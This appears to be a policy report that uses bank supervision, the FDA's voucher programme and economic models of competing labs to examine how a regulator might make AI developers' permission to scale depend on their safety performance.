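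The programme is too new to judge by its effect on research, and much of it isn't aimed at research. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reported that in March 2026 the selection process was still unclear and the FDA had not answered several inquiries from Congress. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *This Week* that FDA staff had raised concerns about political influence. In June the consumer group CSPI (2026) opposed the programme, partly because it thought such short reviews could endanger consumers.

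Officials who can grant faster reviews will be tempted to trade them for other things they want. The FDA's older vouchers at least rewarded companies for developing medicines, but the new ones can reward them for lower prices and American factories. A government that controlled permission to scale AI could just as easily grant it to a developer for building data centres where officials wanted them, even if its models were no safer than its competitors'.

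## Banks whose growth depends on the supervisor's rating

Bank supervision is the closest working precedent for making an AI developer's permission to scale depend on its safety performance. American supervisors examine banks regularly, give each one a confidential rating, and let well-rated banks expand more freely than poorly rated ones.

### What a good rating allows

Examiners rate most banks under a system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (roughly, access to cash) and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then give the bank an overall score on the same scale. In the overall score, they can give some components more weight than others.

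The Federal Reserve uses a separate system to rate the parent companies of the largest banks, mostly those with at least $100 billion in assets. It rates their capital, liquidity, and governance and controls (Federal Register, 2025). The four possible ratings are Broadly Meets Expectations, Conditionally Meets Expectations, Deficient-1 and Deficient-2. A Deficient-1 means that weaknesses put the firm's future safety at significant risk but do not yet materially threaten it.

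These ratings help determine whether a banking group is legally "well managed". A group with this status and enough capital can enter businesses closed to ordinary banking groups, such as underwriting securities. It can also buy certain other financial companies without asking the Federal Reserve first, and it gets faster decisions on some applications. It can lose these freedoms by losing the status. Mergers between banks always need approval, and the Federal Reserve warned in 2014 that poorly rated banks would face significant barriers to getting it.

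Losing well-managed status seems to slow a firm's growth. Between 2020 and 2025, large firms that kept the status throughout increased their assets by an average of 6.7% a year. Firms that lost it grew by 3.5% in the year before the downgrade and 1.1% in the year after. But these firms were already growing more slowly, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that the problems behind the downgrade, or the work of fixing them, could explain some of the later slowdown.

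A second set of limits, called prompt corrective action, tightens by formula as a bank loses capital, which is roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Congress created these limits in 1991, after supervisors had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open during the 1980s while their losses grew. The table gives capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Banks must also meet several other ratios.

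| Category | Capital ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No extra limits |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 6% to 8% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; faces limits on growth; needs approval for acquisitions, branches and new lines of business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | May have to raise capital or sell itself; faces limits on executive pay |
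| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Supervisors normally close it within 90 days |

The formula makes it harder for supervisors to put off a painful decision, and a bank can see in advance what will happen if it loses more capital. But a bank's reported capital often falls only after its loans have gone bad. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that every bank that went through this process and failed in the then-recent financial crisis caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. The losses were about as large, relative to the banks' size, as those at failed banks that had not gone through it. An automatic limit on AI developers would also respond late if it relied on incident records.

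### The Wells Fargo asset cap

The best-known case of a supervisor making a bank's growth depend on better risk management is the cap on Wells Fargo. In 2016 regulators revealed that the bank's employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank later put the possible total at 3.5 million. It had also charged many borrowers for car insurance they didn't need.

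The Federal Reserve blamed Wells Fargo's consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns on a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). It barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans, as long as its average assets over two quarters stayed under the cap.

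The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) set out how the bank could get the cap lifted. Within 60 days, the bank had to submit plans for a more effective board and better control of its compliance and operational risks. Once the Federal Reserve accepted the plans, the bank had to carry them out and hire outside experts to review the work. The Federal Reserve had to approve the experts and the scope of their review, which made it harder for the bank to hire lenient reviewers. The Federal Reserve also had to be satisfied with the result.

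The deadline for the first review was September 30, 2018, so the cap could have lasted less than a year, but it lasted more than seven. In December 2018 Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve had rejected the bank's plans and wanted stronger checks on management. The next month Tim Sloan, then the chief executive, told investors to expect the cap to last through 2019. He left in March 2019, and Charlie Scharf took over that October. The Federal Reserve reportedly accepted a plan only in early 2021, about three years after the order. That September, another regulator fined the bank $250 million, partly for being too slow to fix problems it had already been ordered to fix.

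The Federal Reserve loosened the cap once, in April 2020, by letting Wells Fargo leave certain emergency pandemic loans to businesses out of the total. It made the bank give up the profits from those loans. This looks like a sensible exception, because it met an urgent need without rewarding the bank.

Scharf replaced much of the senior management. By his account, the bank also added about 10,000 people in risk and control jobs and spent about $2.5 billion a year more on this work than in 2018. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, after reviewing the bank's repairs and the outside assessment and doing its own assessment. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended it after a second outside review, which had to check whether the improvements were effective and would last once they were part of ordinary business. An AI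 regulator could copy this arrangement by letting a developer resume scaling after one review but keeping it under special supervision until it passed another.

Wells Fargo first estimated that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. The cost grew as its rivals expanded. Bank of America's assets rose by about 43% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo's barely changed. If Wells Fargo had kept pace, it would have had roughly $840 billion more in assets by the end of 2024. At a profit of 1% of assets, it would then have been earning about $8 billion more a year. This is only a rough estimate, since a bank with such poor controls might have grown more slowly anyway, or grown and made expensive mistakes.

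It is hard to say how much of the repair the cap caused, because the bank was under so much other pressure. It paid $385 million in 2019 to settle the car insurance case, one of many penalties and settlements that House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed in a letter to the Federal Reserve. In 2022 it agreed to pay $3.7 billion over its treatment of consumers. It was also working through several other regulators' orders. Reuters' *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order* (2025) counts five that ended between January and mid-March 2025. When the last part of the 2018 order ended, the bank had no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

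The cap probably added an incentive that the fines did not, because it cost Wells Fargo more each year until the bank satisfied the Federal Reserve. But the bank made much more progress under Scharf than under Sloan, even though the cap was equally strict under both. A strong incentive to fix a problem does not help much if the people in charge can't fix it. This would be a bigger obstacle in AI, where even the best researchers don't know how to show that a highly capable model is safe.

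The cap also affected how Wells Fargo used its limited balance sheet. The bank planned to reduce some corporate deposits to free up space. This did little harm, but Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining loss would lead AI developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more harmful.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Capital rules give banks another kind of conditional permission. Suppose a bank has $8 billion of capital and must hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets. It can lend $100 billion if its loans count at full value, or about $167 billion if it can show that they are safe enough to count at 60%. This is a form of sliding permission, because each reduction in measured risk lets the bank lend more. Since the 2000s, international rules have allowed many large banks to estimate much of that risk with their own models.

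*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies how German banks used this freedom. Germany introduced the new approach in 2007, and banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time. The same bank could therefore have some loans under its own models and others under the older, standard rules, so the researchers could compare the two.

Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' models predicted, or 5 to 10 more defaults per 1,000 loans, according to a 2016 version of the paper by Behn and colleagues. Honest mistakes could explain part of this, since the financial crisis began soon after the change and surprised almost everyone. But the banks that had most to gain from low estimates understated risk the most. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they assessed with their own models, so they seem to have known these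 loans were riskier than they told the regulator.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the chances of default that different banks reported for the same borrower. They used data on American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company together. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks than their fellow lenders. Across a whole portfolio, the gap in estimated default rates could reach one percentage point, enough to improve the typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third. Bad luck, such as a surprise recession, can't explain these gaps, because the banks were assessing the same company at the same time.

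In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng studied banks' trading instead of their loans. Large banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.6 days a quarter. When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the reported level on about 1.3 more days in the next quarter. Banks understated their risk most when the whole financial system was under strain and regulators most needed accurate figures.

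Supervisors were already checking these reports against actual losses, but the penalty for getting them wrong was small. Under the rules at the time, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times its reported figure. If losses exceeded that figure on more than four of 250 trading days, the multiplier rose, up to a maximum of four. If the true figure was $100 million, an honest bank needed $300 million of capital. A bank that reported $50 million needed $200 million even at the maximum multiplier, so it still gained by underreporting unless supervisors stopped it from using its model.

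AI developers also run many of the tests that determine whether they may go ahead. These studies suggest that a regulator should watch a developer most closely when it urgently needs a good result, for example because it is about to run out of money or fall behind a rival. The regulator could also have several developers assess the same model and look for any that consistently treat their own models more leniently. This would be harder than comparing banks' loan estimates, because developers would have to share access to valuable systems.

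Another defence is to limit how much a bank can gain from its own estimate. In 2017 the international committee that writes these rules agreed on a floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets under its own models would have to be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard rules. In the earlier example, the bank could lend no more than about $138 billion, however low its model's estimate of the loans' risk. An AI regulator could similarly let a good safety score raise a developer's limit, but only up to a fixed maximum.

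Behn and colleagues argue in a research brief on their findings that simpler, more transparent rules would make the financial system safer. Simple rules are harder to game with a model, but banks have found ways around them too.

### Stopping just short of a threshold

A bank's size is the simplest thing to regulate, and American law has imposed extra rules on banks that reach certain asset thresholds. After the financial crisis, a bank that reached $10 billion in assets faced a cap on the fees it could charge shops for debit-card payments, and examinations by a new consumer regulator. Stricter safety rules began at $50 billion until Congress raised that threshold in 2018.

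Some banks responded by growing more slowly as they approached these limits. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson found this pattern at both thresholds in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (2018). New York Community Bank openly sold loans for several years to keep its average assets below $50 billion.

Suppose the fee cap reduces a bank's income by 20 cents per payment and its customers make 100 million payments a year. Crossing $10 billion in assets then costs the bank $20 million a year. If it earns 1% on its assets, it needs another $2 billion of assets to make up the loss. So it makes sense for the bank to stop at $9.9 billion or jump well past $12 billion, perhaps by buying another bank.

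Sudden growth can be more dangerous for a bank than steady growth. New York Community Bank bought one bank in 2022 and much of a failed bank in 2023, which took it past $100 billion in assets, where stricter rules applied. In January 2024 it reported a loss and cut its dividend, partly to build up capital for those rules. Its shares fell by more than a third in a day. Bad property loans were also to blame, but the bank had less time to prepare for the rules than if it had grown gradually.

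An AI rule that applied only above a certain amount of training compute would probably have both effects. Some developers would stop just below the limit, and others would wait until they could afford a run far above it. Those runs would bring the largest jumps in capability and be the hardest to assess. Duties that increased gradually with size would weaken both incentives, but officials would find them harder to administer.

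### Silicon Valley Bank

Ratings can also fail because examiners are too slow. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, collapsed in March 2023. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, that criticized the Fed's own supervision.

The bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Supervisors repeatedly noticed weak risk management but rated its governance satisfactory from 2017 through 2021. In 2021 the company became large enough to move to a different team of supervisors, who applied tougher standards. That team did not issue its first ratings until August 2022, when it gave the parent company a Deficient-1 for governance and controls and lowered the bank's own management rating to 3.

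The company then no longer counted as well managed, which restricted its ability to expand by buying other businesses. But it had grown mostly by taking deposits from start-ups, which required no permission, and its rapid growth was already over. Supervisors also began drafting an informal agreement to require the company to fix its problems, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. By then, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

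The bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In 2022 its model showed that it was taking more interest-rate risk than its internal limits allowed. According to the review, managers responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. This brought the measured risk back within the limits without making the bank safer. When the bank announced in March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

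Prompt corrective action did not help either. The bank's official capital ratios were well above the highest threshold until the end, because the rules did not count most of the losses on bonds it had not yet sold.

Examiners do learn things that a balance sheet doesn't show. A proposal by the banking agencies in the Federal Register (2026) cites research showing that supervisory ratings predict bank failures better than balance-sheet figures alone. In this case, too, examiners had found some of the right problems, but they were slow to lower the bank's rating, and the lower rating restricted the wrong activity.

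An AI company could change even faster than a bank between assessments. If a lab's models improved as much in six months as a bank changes in three years, an annual rating would often be out of date. A safer rule would end permission after a certain amount of growth, so that a developer had to pass a new assessment before doubling in scale again.

### Easier ratings since 2025

By the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 firms in the Federal Reserve's rating system for large institutions were rated not well managed. The Federal Reserve doubted that so many deserved that rating, because their capital ratios averaged about three percentage points higher than those of the well-managed firms. One critic replied that Congress had deliberately made capital and management separate requirements, since a bank with plenty of capital can still be badly run. Silicon Valley Bank is an example.

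In November 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to relax the rule that a firm lost its well-managed status if it had a single Deficient-1 rating, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). Since January 2026, a firm with one Deficient-1 has been able to keep the status if its other two ratings are at least Conditionally Meets Expectations. The Federal Reserve expected between three and seven firms to benefit. It also dropped the presumption that a Deficient-1 would lead to enforcement action.

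Barr, who was still a governor, cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) gave the example of a firm with material weaknesses in its capital planning and serious deficiencies in cybersecurity and internal audit, which could now count as well managed and buy other companies. He argued that the change gave large banks less reason to fix serious problems. The Federal Reserve conceded that firms might be "marginally less incentivized" to deal quickly with the causes of a single Deficient-1, but it expected the effect to be small because supervisors could still take enforcement action and a further downgrade would still end the firm's well-managed status.

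Silicon Valley Bank's parent would have passed the new test on its own ratings, as some opponents pointed out, but the group would still have lost its status because the bank's management was rated 3. The second rating system therefore provides some protection, though it is changing too.

On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026), a council that coordinates American bank supervision, finalised the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years and recommended that its members adopt it. The proposal it published in May would have ended the special weight given to management, the component that had influenced overall ratings most. Examiners would generally have given management a 3 or worse only if its weaknesses created a material financial risk, or in cases such as serious lawbreaking or unreliable reporting. They would also have stopped treating how well managers responded to recommendations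 from auditors and supervisors as a separate factor.

Individual agencies still have to adopt the final version. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, will use the old system until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). But the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had already told their examiners in August to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026).

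There is a reasonable case for this shift. If examiners mark banks down for missing documents, banks will produce more documents, and both banks and examiners may pay less attention to a risk that could cause the bank to fail. One commenter on the Federal Reserve's rule blamed this focus on documents for the failure to deal with Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses. However, bad management often shows up before bad financial results, so examiners who wait for material financial risk could downgrade a bank even later. The May proposal also acknowledged that banks might neglect practices that no longer affected their ratings.

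These changes also show how hard it is to keep a demanding standard once many firms fail it. With nearly half of the largest banks barred from certain kinds of expansion, regulators had to decide whether the banks or the test was at fault, and they changed the test. An AI regulator would probably face this choice sooner, because it would assess only a few large developers, each with powerful supporters.

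### How the hope of a better status can replace a large fine

A regulator that can't impose large fines may still be able to get a firm to behave well. The economist Winston Harrington showed how in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). He was trying to explain why American companies seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, even though inspectors rarely visited or fined them.

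In his model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. It inspects the strict group more often and punishes violations there more heavily. A firm in the lenient group caught breaking the rules moves to the strict group, and a firm in the strict group can move back if an inspector finds it obeying the rules.

Suppose compliance costs a firm $100,000 a year and the largest legal fine is $150,000. If the regulator has a 50% chance of inspecting each firm in a given year, a violator pays an average of $75,000 a year in fines. This is less than the cost of compliance, so the firm never complies.

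Now suppose the regulator inspects each firm in the lenient group with a 10% probability each year and doesn't fine violators, but moves them to the strict group. There, it inspects each firm with a 50% probability each year, fines violators $150,000, and returns compliant firms to the lenient group. A firm that complies only in the strict group spends an average of ten years in the lenient group at no cost, then an average of two years in the strict group at $100,000 a year. Over the 12 years, it pays $200,000, or about $16,700 a year.

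| What the firm does | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Never complies, and stays in the strict group | $75,000 |
| Complies only in the strict group | $16,700 |
| Always complies | $100,000 |

Although the fine is no larger than before, the firm now complies while it is in the strict group because compliance earns it, on average, ten years of lower costs afterwards. The regulator also inspects this firm less often, in only about one year in six instead of one in two.

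The firm still breaks the rules in the lenient group, where it spends most of its time. A regulator can change this by making membership of the lenient group valuable in itself, as well-managed status is for a bank. Suppose firms in the lenient group also get permission to expand, worth B a year. A firm that always complies gains B − $100,000 a year. A firm that complies only in the strict group has permission for 10 years out of 12, so it gains (10B − $200,000)/12 a year on average. Always complying is better if B is more than $500,000.

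More frequent inspections reduce the reward the regulator needs to offer. If it inspects each firm in the lenient group with a 25% chance each year, a violator keeps its permission for only four years on average before it has to spend two in the strict group. Always complying is then better if B is more than $200,000. For AI developers, permission to scale could easily be worth far more than compliance costs, so occasional inspections could be enough to make them comply, provided that inspectors can recognise violations. The banks that misreported their risks show that inspectors often can't.

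Firms must also believe they can return to the lenient group. In the version without permission to expand, a firm in the strict group does better to stop complying and pay the fines if it expects to wait more than 30 years for release. If it discounts future costs by 10% a year, it gives up once the expected wait exceeds about 14 years. Wells Fargo kept trying for more than seven years, but it was profitable enough to wait. An AI developer that expected to fall hopelessly behind within a year might try to get the rule changed instead.

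## What models of competing labs say

The firms in Harrington's model respond only to a regulator. An AI developer also has rivals, and competition may lead it to drop precautions it would otherwise have taken. Researchers have modelled such races mathematically, and some have had people and language models play them as games.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum M, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

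A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. If enmity is 1, losing to that rival is as bad as a disaster, and if it is 0, the team doesn't care which of them wins.

Cutting safety a little gives a team a better chance of winning but makes any victory more dangerous. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, these effects balance when each team sets its safety at M divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a limit of 1. With M = 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety of only 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. Each team is less likely to win when there are five, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it does. Halving the five teams' enmity would cut the chance of disaster to 20%.

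The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for M = 2 and an enmity of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because it shows teams when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety far enough that the runner-up won't try to win by cutting its own. The strongest team's safety then equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70% for a lead of 0.3 and 40% for a lead of 0.6.

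Adding teams can make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At M = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

### When two labs can slow down together

Unlike real labs, the teams in this model choose only once and can't adjust to what their rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

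*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without any agreement. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed z, which is less than full speed and which neither firm can change. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

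Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but its own capability matters more. The firms may both race at full speed forever, or they may pace themselves by moving along the safety threshold at speed z once they are level. If one firm is slightly ahead, it can slow down until the other catches up.

Suppose full-speed development adds 60 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth and subtracts 40 points from its rival's. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both slow to half speed to keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 10%. When the hazard rate is below 10% a year, the extra growth outweighs the extra risk for the firms, so they race.

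In one model, a firm that develops at full speed instead of half speed adds 30 percentage points to its own growth. When the hazard rate is above 30% a year, the leading firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never will, so the firms won't race indefinitely. Between 10% and 30%, either constant racing or a slower pace can sustain itself. Both firms would prefer the slower pace, but neither can bring it about alone.

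| Speed at which safety advances | Hazard rate at which firms only race | Hazard rate at which either outcome can last | Hazard rate at which only pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of full speed | Below 10% a year | 10% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 80% of full speed | Below 4% a year | 4% to 12% | Above 12% |

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth while they wait for safety to improve. But the firms may not slow down if they are already far above the threshold, since a leader would have to wait a long time, at some risk, for safety to catch up.

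The region where firms only race is the most worrying. A hazard rate of 9% a year would appal most of the public, but it doesn't slow the firms in this example because they count only their own lost profits. The paper notes that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they also cared about the harm to society.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival can see a firm's progress only when the firm releases a model, some time after developing it, the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead before the rival responds. With the same numbers, a hazard rate of 12% a year, and firms that discount future profits by 25% a year, the paper's formula implies pacing can survive a delay of up to about eight months. At a hazard rate of 20% a year, it can survive a delay of more than three and a half years, because racing is much more dangerous. The paper suggests that evaluators embedded in the labs,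 such as METR's team at Anthropic, could shorten the delay.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but competitors use information differently in the two models. In the earlier model, a team uses it to work out how little safety it can get away with, while in the later one, a firm uses it to check that its rival is still holding back and to respond if it isn't. Labs respond to one another over months and years, so the later model is probably the better guide. But an evaluator might still do harm by publishing exactly how close the runner-up is to the leader.

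Monitoring can also backfire when firms only partly trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point, where further progress would add less to profit than to risk. Both may race until disaster strikes if they learn this too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops.

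With moderate trust, faster monitoring can at first make an early stop less likely. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. This problem disappears once monitoring is fast enough. A regulator that only slightly improves what labs know about one another could therefore make an early stop less likely for a time.

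### Why labs might race so fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race between three labs, from AI that can automate the engineering behind machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize. A lab with a one-year head start over two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, instead of one in three.

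A lab in this model will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces risk by enough. For a racing lab, a month's delay has to cut the total hazard over the whole period by about 8.3 percentage points. That figure has three parts:

- 0.25 points because the lab prefers to receive its profits sooner.
- 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, since the rest falls on the other two labs.
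- 7.5 points because a month's delay makes it less likely to win the prize.

If a common rule slowed all three labs together, none would lose ground to the others, and each would take all of the danger into account. The labs would then accept a month's delay to reduce the danger by only 0.25 points.

| What the labs do | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
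|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The model assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months labs would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. Even a research share of 0.06% would then give them more compute for research than they originally had in total. Companies probably would not keep buying chips at that rate for almost six years while barely using them for research.

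One lab acting alone achieves much less. If one of the three labs cut its research to 0.06%, the others would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%.

The paper also explains why the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits, would not slow the race. The Accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed, so a lab gains as much as before from going faster. Audits might lead labs to do more safety work, but this has limited effect in the model. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1%.

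These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The paper also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and works out how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. It therefore can't prove that competition for the prize drives real labs. If the chance of catastrophe in an all-out race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less than half of the difference on average. For periods shorter than about 13 months, no prize makes the labs spend the assumed half of their compute on capability research.

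The direction of the results is more believable than their size. A lab that slows down alone gives up some of its chance of leading the market, while everyone shares the gain in safety. But the model assumes that labs earn no revenue from customers during the race and that the danger ends when the race does. Either assumption could affect how much delay the model predicts labs would accept.

The same model suggests that if every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs would keep some findings private or publish them late, and foreign rivals would read whatever was published.

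### What people do in a race game

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them forward one step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

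The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had made an unsafe move, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions. In the 90% version, a winner who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds would face a 45% chance of a setback.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who disliked risk in a separate test would make fewer unsafe moves. Neither prediction came true. They then searched the data from 338 participants for other patterns, and the clearest was that players imitated their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80% higher if the rival had just made one.

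The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. If both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. If the player had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly negative. A losing player also risked little by playing unsafe, since only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. A real lab that was losing might also feel it had little left to protect, but its accidents could hurt other people.

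Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was.

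In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when its instructions described it as fond of risk, it made them 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading, possibly because a player who keeps making unsafe moves is more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position made almost no difference to how often it made unsafe moves.

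It isn't clear that the models understood the game. In the most thorough check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the game after a move only 22% of the time. Telling the models to adopt the most risk-loving personality instead of the most cautious one also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The replication therefore gives little support to a general rule that falling behind makes players reckless.

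### Adding conditional permission to the race

None of these researchers modelled a regulator that lets safer labs go faster. Adding one to their models requires extra assumptions, so the results are suggestions, not findings from the papers.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one point. If a regulator gives back a fraction k of that point by letting safer teams move faster, a team gains less ground by cutting safety. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the level of safety that teams choose then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − k). With five teams, M = 2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 60% without the reward to 20% at k = 0.5 and to zero at k = 0.6. The regulator can therefore eliminate the risk in this example by giving back only part of what teams lose through safety.

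This works only to the extent that the assessor can tell safe teams from teams that merely have good paperwork. If every team could earn full credit with paperwork alone, all would move forward by the same amount and their relative positions would not change. They would then choose the same low level of safety as before, and the chance of disaster would return to 60%.

The example also makes conditional permission look better than it should, because extra speed carries no danger of its own in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extra speed is itself dangerous. Suppose a regulator in that model lets any lab that spends 25% of its compute on safety go as fast as it likes. If all three labs meet this condition and then race, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6%. If they meet the same condition but the regulator also keeps the common limit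 on research, the chance is 4.1%.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much permission to scale would be worth to a lab. Suppose the commercial prize is worth $1 trillion. A one-month head start would raise the chance of winning for one of three evenly matched labs by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $17 billion. A one-year head start would be worth about $220 billion. With that much at stake, a lab could afford to spend heavily on real safety work or on work that only raises its safety score.

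If all three labs earned the same permission, however, none would get a head start. Each would have to keep earning it to avoid falling behind, and all three would be developing faster. A regulator could instead fix the industry's total speed and give safer labs a larger share of it, so that labs would still compete on safety without speeding up the industry as a whole.

When one lab earns permission to scale, its rivals may cut corners to keep up. Labs outside the rule, perhaps in another country, can drop their precautions to go faster, but labs covered by it can't legally do that, so they are more likely to try to raise their scores, hide some of their research or lobby for an easier test. The experiment suggests the greater danger comes when a rival visibly gets away with something unsafe, because players copied unsafe moves more reliably than they reacted to being behind. If a regulator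 approved a careless leader, other labs might follow its example.

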